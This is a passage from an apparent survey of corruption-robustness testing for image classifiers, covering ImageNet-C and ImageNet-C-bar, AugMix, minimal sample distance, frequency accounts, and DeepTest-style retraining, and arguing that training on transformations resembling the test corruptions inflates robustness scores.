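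A plausible explanation is that noise spoils the finest detail in an image, so a network that trains on it learns to rely on coarser shapes. Blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also damage fine detail but leave the coarser shapes largely intact. Fog and low contrast weaken the coarser shapes too, and training on noise didn't help with them. If this explanation is right, how much the training helps depends on how similarly the training and test distortions affect the image. Later experiments examined this idea directly.

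This still leaves a conflict with the results of Geirhos and colleagues, because training on Gaussian noise alone more than doubled accuracy here on impulse noise, which is another name for salt-and-pepper noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment used far stronger noise, and a rough calculation supports them. The uniform noise in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but the images had only 30% of their contrast. That is comparable to a standard deviation of 0.67 on a full-contrast photograph. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38.

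The networks also had different starting points. Without noise training, the network in the earlier experiment performed at chance on both kinds of noise, while the one that Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned already classified 29% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, among 1,000 classes. Extending a partial ability may be easier than creating one, and Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from random weights, as in the earlier experiment. The clean images in each batch probably don't explain the whole difference, because the two networks trained on everything except one noise also saw clean photographs and still failed on the missing noise. Whether two distortions belong to one transformation family therefore seems to depend on their strength and the training method, as well as on how they look.

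The improvement on blur and compression is evidence that training on one distortion can help with others, so a tester shouldn't assume that a network trained on noise has learned only noise. However, Rusak and colleagues chose the strength of their noise by comparing scores on ImageNet-C, so the test had some influence on the training. An average also doesn't show which corruptions account for a gain. The group also trained a network on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions, and it averaged 46.4%. About three quarters of its total gain came from the three noise corruptions, which are closely related to speckle noise.

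It isn't always obvious when a test corruption counts as seen. Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets if they judged that the training overlapped with the test. In a further experiment, they trained a network to generate whatever noise confused the classifier most. They bracketed the score when this noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but not when neighbouring pixels could vary together, because they judged that noise different enough from the test noise. The classifiers trained on these two kinds of noise scored almost the same on the three noise corruptions, between 64% and 66%. The one trained on noise that could vary together did better on snow, at 39% compared with 36%. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to snow looking like the blotchy noise in its training.

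Transfer also depends on the images. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on fog from 50% to 91% for the handwritten digits of MNIST-C, but the same kind of training slightly lowered accuracy on fog for photographs.

Training on one kind of distortion can greatly reduce accuracy on others. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-152, it was somewhat better on pixelation, but its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on low contrast. A test on pixelation alone would have shown only the improvement. The network also had an extra layer for removing noise, so the training may not be the only cause.

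### Experiments from 2026

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the 2018 networks and the human observers, looking at their mistakes instead of their accuracy. A pair of classes is lopsided if, for example, a system often calls a cat a dog but seldom calls a dog a cat. People's confusions were lopsided in 71% of the pairs, but only mildly, with an average difference of 0.042 between the two directions. The confusions of the neural networks taken together were lopsided in 54% of the pairs, with an average difference of 0.141. The networks tended to assign many different images to a few categories.

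Training on distortions removed the strong biases but did not produce the human pattern. Networks trained on a single distortion had an average difference of 0.030, below the human figure, but lopsided confusions in only 50% of the pairs. They were also more accurate than people. Caglar and colleagues describe these networks as tested on all the distortions, but that is hard to reconcile with their high accuracy, because single-distortion networks did badly outside their own distortion in 2018. The accuracy makes more sense if each network was tested only on the distortion it had trained on.

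The reanalysis showed that the network matched people's score on a noise test in a different way from people. The match is therefore weaker evidence that the network would cope with distortions it has never met, as people do with many. Caglar and colleagues also examined 15 more modern systems, including vision transformers, and every family of them had a narrower and stronger pattern of confusions than people did. These results concern errors, however, and don't measure transfer to new distortions.

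The other recent experiment concerns weather. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared ways of training a small network to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign. All the methods started from the same 19,610 clean images, and they differed in what they added:

- The plain method added nothing.
- Adversarial training added tiny calculated changes to the pixels.
- AugMix added random mixtures of standard image edits.
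- Three model-based methods added snow or rain from a generator, a network that had learned how weather alters a picture. One method drew the weather at random, one picked the most confusing of ten samples, and one searched step by step for weather that confused the classifier.

The test images came from CURE-TSR, a traffic-sign collection with snow and rain at five severities. In the heaviest snow, the model-based methods scored about 76%, the plain network below 70%, and AugMix about 55%. In the heaviest rain, the plain network scored 57.9%, AugMix scored 29.7%, and the model-based methods scored between 59.2% and 62.8% when trained on heavy rain.

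The model-based methods trained on generated snow for the snow test and on generated rain for the rain test, so despite the title, these results don't show transfer from snow to rain. AugMix trained on neither, and the model-based methods' lead over it is mostly evidence that it helps to train on something close to the test. The weather in CURE-TSR is also simulated, with effects added to the images at set strengths, so the experiment compares one imitation of snow with another.

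The AugMix result does bear on transfer. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.3%. When Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested it on traffic signs in heavy rain, accuracy was roughly half that of the plain network. The two results don't cleanly contradict each other, because the traffic-sign study used a much smaller network and 32-by-32-pixel images, and left out the special loss function that normally goes with AugMix. Still, the difference is a reason to measure robustness again when moving from one task to another.

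In their experiments, training on the test conditions did not always give the best score. The step-by-step method reached 70.2% in the heaviest rain after training on mild rain, but only 62.8% after training on heavy rain. In snow, training on the heavy version worked better. Very heavy rain may hide so much of a small sign that the network learns little from it.

### Interventions on the image and in the world

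These experiments can isolate the effect of a training distortion better than comparisons of finished products can. The nine single-distortion networks of Geirhos and colleagues had the same design, length of training and underlying photographs, and differed only in the distortion. The training distortion therefore almost certainly caused the gap between 80.3% and 10.2% on uniform noise. The conclusion is weaker where something else also changed, as with the networks that trained for twice as long.

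*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes an image as the end of a causal chain, which helps show what such a test leaves out. The environment, including the weather, shapes the scene, a sensor records it, and a final processing step may compress or restyle the picture. A robustness test is an intervention on this chain. The tester sets one link to a rare value, such as extreme weather, and this changes the resulting image.

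Fog enters this chain at the start, while JPEG compression is part of the last step. The camera may respond to fog with a longer exposure, which adds motion blur, or with more amplification, which adds noise. A fog function that edits the finished picture leaves out both effects. The experiments can show that training on one such function improves or worsens results on another, at the strengths and on the kinds of images that the researchers chose. Measuring how the network behaves when real fog changes the whole chain requires images that a camera recorded in fog.

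## Experiments on augmentations that only resemble the test corruptions

Most research on ImageNet-C follows the rule against training on the exact test functions. But training on images that resemble the test corruptions can also help a network, so much of the circularity remains under this rule.

### Following the rule

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, followed the rule carefully. Their method makes three altered copies of a photograph, each through a chain of one to three random edits such as rotating or shifting. It blends the copies with random weights and then blends the result with the original. Training minimises

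L(p(x), y) + λ × JS(p(x), p(x′), p(x″))

Here p(x) is the class probabilities the network gives the original photograph, x′ and x″ are two different blends of it, and y is the label. The first term is the ordinary training loss. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they differ more, and λ sets its weight. The second term in effect uses an invariance relation as a training objective.

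The edits come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of edits with the best accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the edits that overlap with ImageNet-C (contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, and a blanked-out square) and used no noise or blur. They also changed a competing method, Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a random patch of each training image. Because Gaussian noise is in ImageNet-C, they replaced it with uniform noise.

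The replacement may have achieved little because the two kinds of noise look so similar. However, Geirhos and colleagues' results show that robustness to one kind of noise doesn't always transfer to another that looks like it.

Mintun and colleagues checked in a small experiment whether the rule is enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of edit, and overlaid several randomly edited copies of every image, as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on geometric edits, such as shifts, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour edits did no better than that network. This is probably because several slightly shifted copies of a picture, overlaid, look like a photograph taken with a moving camera.

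A developer of the street detector could do the same with fog by promising not to train on the tester's fog function, then lowering the contrast of the training images and overlaying pale blotches. This would keep the promise but make the test much less useful.

### Minimal sample distance

To study resemblance in general, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure it. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only standard cropping and mirroring, and read off the numbers in its last layer before the classification. Write h(x) for these numbers. A transformation t then has a position in the network's feature space, which is the average change that it makes to them:

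F(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Two transformations are close if, averaged over 100 images, they change the network's features in similar ways, even if their code has nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, and so does a corruption with random settings. An obvious way to compare the two is to measure the distance between their averages, where a is an augmentation and c is a version of the corruption:

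‖average F(a) − average F(c)‖

The distance between averages predicts errors badly. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance grew in proportion, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. This suggests that a network can learn a corruption from a few examples.

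They therefore replaced the average augmentation with the nearest one. The *minimal sample distance* is the distance from an average corruption to the closest augmentation in a random sample A:

MSD = minimum over a in A of ‖F(a) − average F(c)‖

They used 100,000 augmentations for A and averaged over 100 versions of each corruption.

Suppose feature space is a line and the corruption sits at 0. If 1% of the augmentations fall at 0 and the other 99% at 10, the distance between averages is 9.9, which suggests that the training had little to do with the test. The minimal sample distance is 0, which correctly shows that the network has trained on this corruption. But this measure can also overstate the overlap between training and test, because one close augmentation in 100,000 makes the distance small even though the network may rarely see that augmentation in training.

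### 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues then took nine basic edits, five geometric and four that change colour, and made an augmentation scheme from every possible subset, which gave 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and tested it on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between the schemes' distance from the corruption and their error on it. A correlation of 1 would mean that closer schemes always had lower error, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

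| Rank correlation | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | impulse noise 0.90, motion blur 0.86, shot noise 0.83, defocus blur 0.83 |
| 0.65 to 0.79 | elastic 0.77, zoom blur 0.77, Gaussian noise 0.76, frosted glass 0.69, fog 0.68, frost 0.66, contrast 0.66, snow 0.65 |
| Below 0.40 | pixelation 0.35, JPEG 0.33, brightness 0.27 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. When they measured the distances with a different network, most correlations fell slightly, and brightness dropped to 0.08. They suggest that brightness varies so much between photographs that an average over images represents it poorly. For fog, the 512 schemes follow the trend reasonably well, but AutoAugment's distance from the corruption does not predict its error.

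Variety might also explain the correlation, because a scheme with more edits is more likely to include some close to any given corruption, and variety might help a network for unrelated reasons. An experiment in Mintun and colleagues' supplement makes it unlikely that variety is the full explanation. They sampled 100,000 AugMix transformations, ranked them by closeness to the test corruptions, and trained networks on fixed numbers of them. About 1,000 random transformations were enough to match full AugMix training. About 100 of the closest ones beat it, and the gain from choosing close ones reached roughly 1 percentage point. Training on the most distant ones worsened performance by about 5 points.

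None of those 100 transformations is a test corruption, so training a network on them would comply with the rule, even though the researchers chose them by looking at the test. Few developers would go that far on purpose, but a team that tries many augmentations and keeps whichever scores best on ImageNet-C may unintentionally do the same thing to a lesser degree.

Part of the benefit of augmentation may come simply from adjusting the averages, collected during training, that many networks use to rescale their internal signals. Mintun and colleagues used augmented images to update only these averages in a trained network. The minimal sample distance still predicted the error, though less strongly than after full training.

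### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains much of the improvement on ImageNet-C, the improvement should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark of such corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar, as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to people.
2. They drew 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. They accepted only sets on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
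3. They measured how far each new corruption in a candidate set lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C.
4. They ranked the new corruptions by how much each one added to this distance on average, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten.

The second step has to match difficulty because heavier distortions tend to lie farther from everything else. A search for distance alone would have picked the harshest corruptions, and any drop in performance could have come from their harshness. The researchers also fixed the procedure before they looked at results for any of the augmentation methods, so those results did not influence which corruptions they chose.

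The ten corruptions include several coarse noise patterns, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, regular waves, sparkles, and distortion like that seen through rippling water. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates in percent, and the last two columns show the baseline rate minus each rate. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training photographs in other visual styles. "Learned noise" is the method of Rusak and colleagues in which neighbouring pixels vary together. DeepAugment passes each photograph through a second network that redraws it, while disturbing that network's internal calculations.

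| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
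| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain is smaller on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, so an assessor who used only that benchmark would have judged them equally robust. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. The last three rows are less comparable with the baseline because they come from ready-made networks trained with different settings.

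Patch Gaussian's remaining 1.1-point advantage over the baseline may also come partly from resemblance. Without two of the ten corruptions, a speckled "blue noise" and the checkerboard, its error is 57.2% and the baseline's is 57.4%. Most of the difference comes from the blue noise, which Mintun and colleagues concede is conceptually similar to impulse noise. The two were far apart on their distance measure, perhaps because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. On the remaining eight corruptions, AugMix does better than Patch Gaussian, with an error of 54.3%.

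An augmentation can also lower the average error while raising the error on a particular corruption. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian lowered the average error on the familiar corruptions from 27.0% to 17.0%, and on the new ones from 27.1% to 23.8%. But for one of the new corruptions, the coloured fringes that a poor lens produces, it raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5%. A buyer with cheap cameras would want to know this, but could not learn it from the familiar benchmark.

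### Networks that are robust for other reasons

Mintun and colleagues had matched the difficulty of ImageNet-C-bar on only one ordinary network, so the new set might still be harder for any good network. To check this, they tested five networks that don't owe their robustness mainly to augmentation. Unlike the augmentation methods, these networks did not do consistently worse on the new set. Three had errors 2.3 to 3.4 points lower, one was almost unchanged (52.1% and 52.2%), and the fifth had an error that rose from 38.1% to 39.2%.

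The control is imperfect because the almost unchanged network came from Noisy Student, which uses augmentation along with other techniques, and the five networks differ from the baseline in design or training data. Still, they make it hard to attribute the whole pattern to difficulty.

AugMix and DeepAugment still clearly beat the baseline on corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to breadth, since a scheme that produces many kinds of image is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. Because a small share of similar examples is enough, a developer can add many kinds of edit without losing much on any one of them.

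However, a broader training scheme leaves testers with fewer unfamiliar transformations. A detector trained on a wide range of edits may well be better, but showing this requires corruptions that its developer didn't think of.

Resemblance doesn't easily explain the result for Stylized-ImageNet. Its repainted photographs don't look much like any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet the gain from training on them was two thirds smaller on the new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps with corruptions of fine detail, which are rarer in the new set.

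### Fine detail and broad shading

That suggestion comes from a different account of why augmentation helps. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves carry the broad shading, and high-frequency waves carry edges and texture. Noise affects the high-frequency waves relatively heavily, and many blurs weaken them. Fog and low contrast mostly change the low-frequency waves. A network that learns from noisy images to rely on low-frequency waves should therefore do better on noise and worse on fog.

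Their results for CIFAR-10-C fit this well. The table shows accuracy in percent. Training with AutoAugment leaves out its brightness and contrast edits.

| Test corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 71 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |

Yin and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly. When they added waves of one frequency at a time to the test images, the noise-trained network resisted fast waves much better than the ordinary one did, but resisted the slowest waves less well. They then built a network with a filter in front that removes fast waves. It showed part of the same pattern without any noise training. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% on defocus blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on low contrast.

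The account breaks down when training changes the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which had the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the thinnest, although training on this noise should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. They suspect that this happened because natural images carry most of their content in the low frequencies, so a network can ignore the high frequencies but not the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly argues that random changes to the low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of natural images.

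I think the resemblance and frequency accounts complement each other. Both predict that training on noise helps with noise, so that result doesn't favor either one. The frequency account might explain Stylized-ImageNet's losses, which resemblance doesn't readily explain, but it predicts the wrong result for fog noise. An assessor who selects test corruptions only by their frequencies could mistake two very different transformations for related ones.

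Variety seems to help under either account. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that schemes aimed at one frequency range lose robustness in another, and that mixtures covering several ranges, especially AugMix, avoid much of this loss. It also presents a new scheme that adds single waves to the training images and greatly reduces errors at all frequencies. But the test for that result also adds single waves to the images, so this is another case of training on the kind of transformation used in the test.

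### Splitting the transformations

Machine learning researchers normally divide their images into three sets, one for training, one for validation (choosing settings and comparing versions), and one for a final test. Mintun and colleagues propose dividing transformations the same way. If the aim is robustness to unknown corruptions, the augmentations are the training examples and the corruptions are the test examples. There are few of either, with around ten basic edits in several augmentation schemes and 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. A separate test set matters most when there are so few examples, because they are easy to fit by accident.

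Under this proposal, researchers would apply one set of corruptions for validation and a dissimilar set for testing, both to the usual ImageNet validation images. The final test would use a *held-out family*, a transformation family that had no part in training or tuning. Different code isn't enough to make a family held out. For the street detector, a second fog function from another library would probably belong to the same family as the first.

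Mintun and colleagues advise against using ImageNet-C's four tuning corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) as the held-out set, because they are too similar to the other 15. Yin and colleagues report evidence of this problem for two of the four in an appendix. For each corruption in their list, they trained a network on all the others that their software could apply, and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy on speckle noise rose from 70.4% with ordinary training to 93.5%, and accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 94.5%. Both results are within about two points of the 95.5% that networks trained this way averaged on clean images.

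The training had included shot noise and impulse noise in the first case, and defocus and zoom blur in the second. Performance on fog improved by less than 1 point with the same treatment, though at 90% it also had less room to improve. This experiment doesn't cover spatter or saturation.

*BIRD* trains its teacher networks on the 15 main corruptions and its students only on clean images, then tests the students on these same four corruptions. When the teachers were trained on CIFAR-10 and the students on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method raised the students' average accuracy on clean and corrupted images by about 4.5 points. The paper presents the four as held-out corruptions that measure generalised robustness.

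The result is good evidence that a student can learn robustness from a teacher without seeing a corrupted image. The comparison with other transfer methods is reasonably fair, since they are tested on the same four corruptions. But the result is little evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because a teacher trained on three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur has effectively been trained on speckle noise and Gaussian blur as well. Testing the same students on ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions would have been more informative.

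A good split also becomes less useful as developers tune to it. Yin and colleagues warn against overfitting to held-out corruptions and expect benchmarks to change over time.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers report results on both sets of corruptions. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested many training methods on small images, including TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their method adds computer-generated training images, repaints some images in the style of paintings, and applies random standard edits. Each cell in the table gives the gain in accuracy over the baseline in percentage points, first on the 15 familiar corruptions and then on the corresponding C-bar set.

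| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0 / 12.0 | 14.9 / 11.7 | 11.5 / 3.0 |
| New method | 19.8 / 15.6 | 23.0 / 15.0 | 24.6 / 13.7 |
| Random Erasing | 1.3 / 7.9 | 0.7 / 5.7 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Mixup with CutMix | 3.1 / 9.8 | 4.9 / 11.4 | 5.7 / 7.1 |

The first two rows repeat the pattern of 2021, with gains that shrink but remain substantial in most cases. Gains from noise training also shrink. Siedel and colleagues trained on kinds of noise other than the exact types in the test sets. On CIFAR-10, adding this noise to Random Erasing gained a further 12.2 points on the familiar corruptions but only 3.0 on the new ones.

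The last two rows mostly show the opposite pattern. Random Erasing blanks out parts of the training images, Mixup blends two photographs, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another. On the CIFAR sets, all three help far more with the new corruptions than with the familiar ones. For Random Erasing, I suspect the cause is again resemblance, since the CIFAR version of the new set includes a checkerboard and lines that hide parts of the picture. If so, ImageNet-C-bar isn't a held-out set for a developer who trains with erasing. Whether a family of corruptions is held out depends on the training pipeline, so no benchmark can guarantee it for everyone.

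*Suppress and Diversify*, from 2026, uses full-size ImageNet photographs. Early in training, its method keeps the first-stage network filters that respond most steadily to corrupted images and makes altered copies of them. The scores below are mean corruption errors, so lower is better.

| Network | ImageNet-C, before → after | ImageNet-C-bar, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
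| Network trained with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt, modern training | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

In the first three rows, the method improves the familiar score by 4 to 5 points and the unfamiliar score by about 1 point or not at all. For ConvNeXt, a more recent network, it improves both scores equally. So the gap that Mintun and colleagues found can still appear in 2026, even for a method that isn't mainly a form of augmentation.

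Modern training itself has no such gap here. A comparison of the two ResNet-50s' "before" scores shows that the modern recipe improved the familiar score by 10.2 points and the unfamiliar one by 13.3. The recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, so the table can't show which part produced the gains. According to Siedel and colleagues, leading recipes of this kind include Random Erasing, Mixup and CutMix, which also did well on the new corruptions in their tests. The gap has therefore narrowed for some broad training recipes, but a high score on ImageNet-C alone doesn't show whether a particular network still has it.

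Reporting practice has changed less. Siedel and colleagues use only the 15 original corruptions when they compare their method with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks. Their tables include no score on the unfamiliar corruptions for NoisyMix, the leaderboard's top method on the CIFAR datasets.

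## Software testing studies that retrain a model and test it again

Software engineers who test neural networks have adopted a routine from ordinary debugging, in which a programmer fixes a bug and reruns the test that exposed it. They find images on which a network violates a relation, add such images to the training data, retrain the network and test it again. In ordinary debugging, a pass is convincing partly because other people can read the fix. A reviewer would reject a line that only returned the right answer for the one failing input. But nobody can read a repair in a network's weights, so nearly all the evidence that the repair is general has to come from the second test. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the test uses new transformations and new photographs.

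### DeepTest's relation and its filter

DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving networks, is a good example of retraining and retesting. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built it, liken a network's errors to bugs in ordinary software and propose to fix them by adding to the training data the images that caused them.

DeepTest tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving challenge run by Udacity, an online education company. The networks turn camera images into a steering angle of up to 25 degrees either way, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. DeepTest has nine transformations: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. The fog and rain come from Photoshop filters.

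The obvious relation would require the same steering angle for an image and its foggy version. Tian and colleagues considered this too strict, because a car can safely follow slightly different angles. They used this relation instead:

(label − output on transformed image)² ≤ λ × mean squared error on the originals

The label is the angle a human supplied for the original image, and λ sets the tolerance. The formula doesn't include the network's output on that particular original image. The check is therefore closer to an ordinary accuracy test than to a metamorphic relation, which needs no correct answer.

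This choice allows large changes in steering to pass, and it makes the test easier for networks that do worse on ordinary images. Rambo's mean squared error on the originals was 0.05, so with λ = 5 the relation allows a squared error of up to 0.25. If the errors are in the rescaled units, that is a deviation of 12.5 degrees from the label. On a straight road, Rambo could steer 10 degrees left on the clear image and 10 degrees right on the foggy one, a change of 20 degrees, and the relation would still hold. Epoch had a higher error of 0.10, which widens its tolerance to almost 18 degrees.

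Some transformations also change the right answer. After a 30-degree rotation, for example, nobody can say what the steering angle should be without looking at the picture. To avoid false alarms, Tian and colleagues kept only the transformation settings that satisfied a second condition:

|mean squared error on transformed images − mean squared error on originals| ≤ ε

This filter removes many invalid tests, but its criterion for validity is the network's own performance. If a network failed on nearly every slightly blurred image, its average error would exceed the limit, and the filter would discard that blur setting along with the evidence of a serious weakness.

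Tian and colleagues exempted rain and fog from the filter because neither should change the steering angle. With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, they counted 6,339 errors across the three networks, of which 5,189 came from fog and rain. After checking by hand, they judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false alarms. Raising the tolerance from λ = 1 to λ = 10 reduced the count for fog alone from 9,018 to 2,801.

### Retraining on synthetic rain and fog

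Tian and colleagues made rainy and foggy versions of the images in one Udacity recording. They retrained Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66% of these synthetic images, then tested it on the other 34% and on the clear versions of that 34%.

| Test images | Mean squared error before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear originals | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Synthetic fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
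| Synthetic rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

The paper describes this as an accuracy improvement of up to 46%, which is the reduction in squared error on rain. Epoch learned to steer better in this synthetic rain and fog without getting worse on clear images. The results are much weaker evidence that it steers better in rain and fog in general, because the same filters produced the training and test images.

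A random split probably also puts near-copies of the test photographs into the training set, because neighbouring frames in a driving recording look almost alike. If individual synthetic images were drawn at random, as the description suggests, Epoch may even have been trained on the rainy version of a frame and tested on the foggy version.

Retraining also exposed Epoch to a new recording, because its original training data came from a different one. Retraining on clear frames from the new recording might have improved it as well, but Tian and colleagues report no such comparison. The results give some reason to suspect that the new recording contributed to the improvement. After retraining, Epoch did better in synthetic rain than on the clear originals, although rain should make steering harder, plausibly because retraining had included rainy and foggy frames from this recording but not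 clear ones.

Other useful measurements are missing. DeepTest includes seven more transformations, such as blur and contrast, but reports results for the retrained network only on rain and fog. Tian and colleagues give that network's average error but not how often it violates the relation, so the number of repaired failures is unknown. Epoch, the network they retrained, had made only 199 of the 5,189 fog and rain errors. Rambo made 4,112 errors in fog alone, but the paper gives no retraining result for it.

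Tian and colleagues acknowledge that real conditions may differ from their images, for example in the position of the sun or the size and angle of the raindrops. Their experiment includes no test in real rain or fog, so it measures improvement only on a proxy for those conditions.

### Reusing the same transformations in the second test

Later studies often repeat this design. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, applied DeepTest's idea to MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained networks on ordinary or transformed digits and tested them on either kind. A network trained and tested on ordinary digits was right 99.26% of the time. The table shows the other combinations for three of the strongest settings.

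| Transformation | Ordinary training, transformed test | Transformed training, transformed test | Transformed training, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (90) | 57.04% | 98.45% | 98.72% |
| Shearing (85) | 62.48% | 97.27% | 98.91% |
| Zooming (2.5 to 3.5) | 23.56% | 97.18% | 17.21% |

For rotation and shearing, the retrained networks do well on both ordinary and transformed digits. For zooming, the retrained network scores 97% on zoomed digits but fails on most ordinary ones. A true invariance relation would reveal this problem, but a test that scores only the zoomed digits would miss it. DeepTest's relation might also miss it, because a large error on the originals widens its tolerance.

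Ahuja and colleagues conclude that networks perform much better on augmented data when they have also been trained on it. Their results support this for every transformation applied on its own. Two of their tables for combined transformations show the opposite, but these tables probably have two rows swapped. They list 99.32% accuracy on rotated and shifted digits for a network trained on ordinary digits, although the same rotation alone had reduced accuracy to 96.23%. Each network trained on transformed digits was tested on the same transformations, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on rotated digits helps with sheared ones.

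Mostafa and colleagues retrain and test a network in a loop. Their program tests the network on a pool of metamorphic relations, uses the relations that the network fails as the strong augmentations in the next round of training, then tests it on the pool again. Most of their experiments ran for 30 rounds. They define robustness as the share of metamorphic tests that the network passes, so the training directly targets the score.

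Their report, a student project at the Technical University of Munich, states an average gain of 17 percentage points in this measure, but its tables show smaller gains over standard training methods. The figures below are averages over four training algorithms, and "accuracy" means top-5 accuracy.

| Data | Robustness, standard → retraining on failures | Accuracy, standard → retraining on failures |
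|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, few images | 75.75% → 84.75% | 67.5% → 63.25% |
| CIFAR-100, few images | 72.5% → 72.5% | 12% → 11% |
| CIFAR-100, many labelled images | 100% → 100% | 24.75% → 26.25% |

On CIFAR-10, robustness rose by 9 points but accuracy fell by 4. On CIFAR-100, one network trained by a standard method passed every metamorphic test although its accuracy was 6%, when guessing would give 5%. It was probably giving nearly the same answer to every image. Mostafa and colleagues report accuracy alongside robustness to expose such cases.

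The experiments with few images used 0.1% of each dataset, or about 60 images, and kept a fifth of those for testing. With a dozen test images, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

A further experiment used a relation that was itself wrong. It turned MNIST digits upside down and changed their labels by a rule that correctly turned a 6 into a 9 but also turned a 2 into a 5, although an upside-down 2 still looks like a 2. The same rule labeled both the training and the test images, so a network could be marked right on the upside-down 2s only by learning to call them 5s.

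Researchers who study drone detection in camera images have run similar experiments without calling them repair. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) compares a standard detector with one trained partly on synthetic fog, using mean average precision, a common score that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. Training on fog raised the score by 0.320 in moderate fog. In heavy fog the score rose from 0.022 to 0.093, so the detector still missed most of the drones. The advantage held when the experimenters varied the brightness of the simulated haze, but that changes only one setting of the fog formula and doesn't introduce a new family.

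*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) attributes such gains to training on fog, which "reduces the train–test mismatch". The experiment used synthetic fog for both training and testing.

### Testing on unedited images

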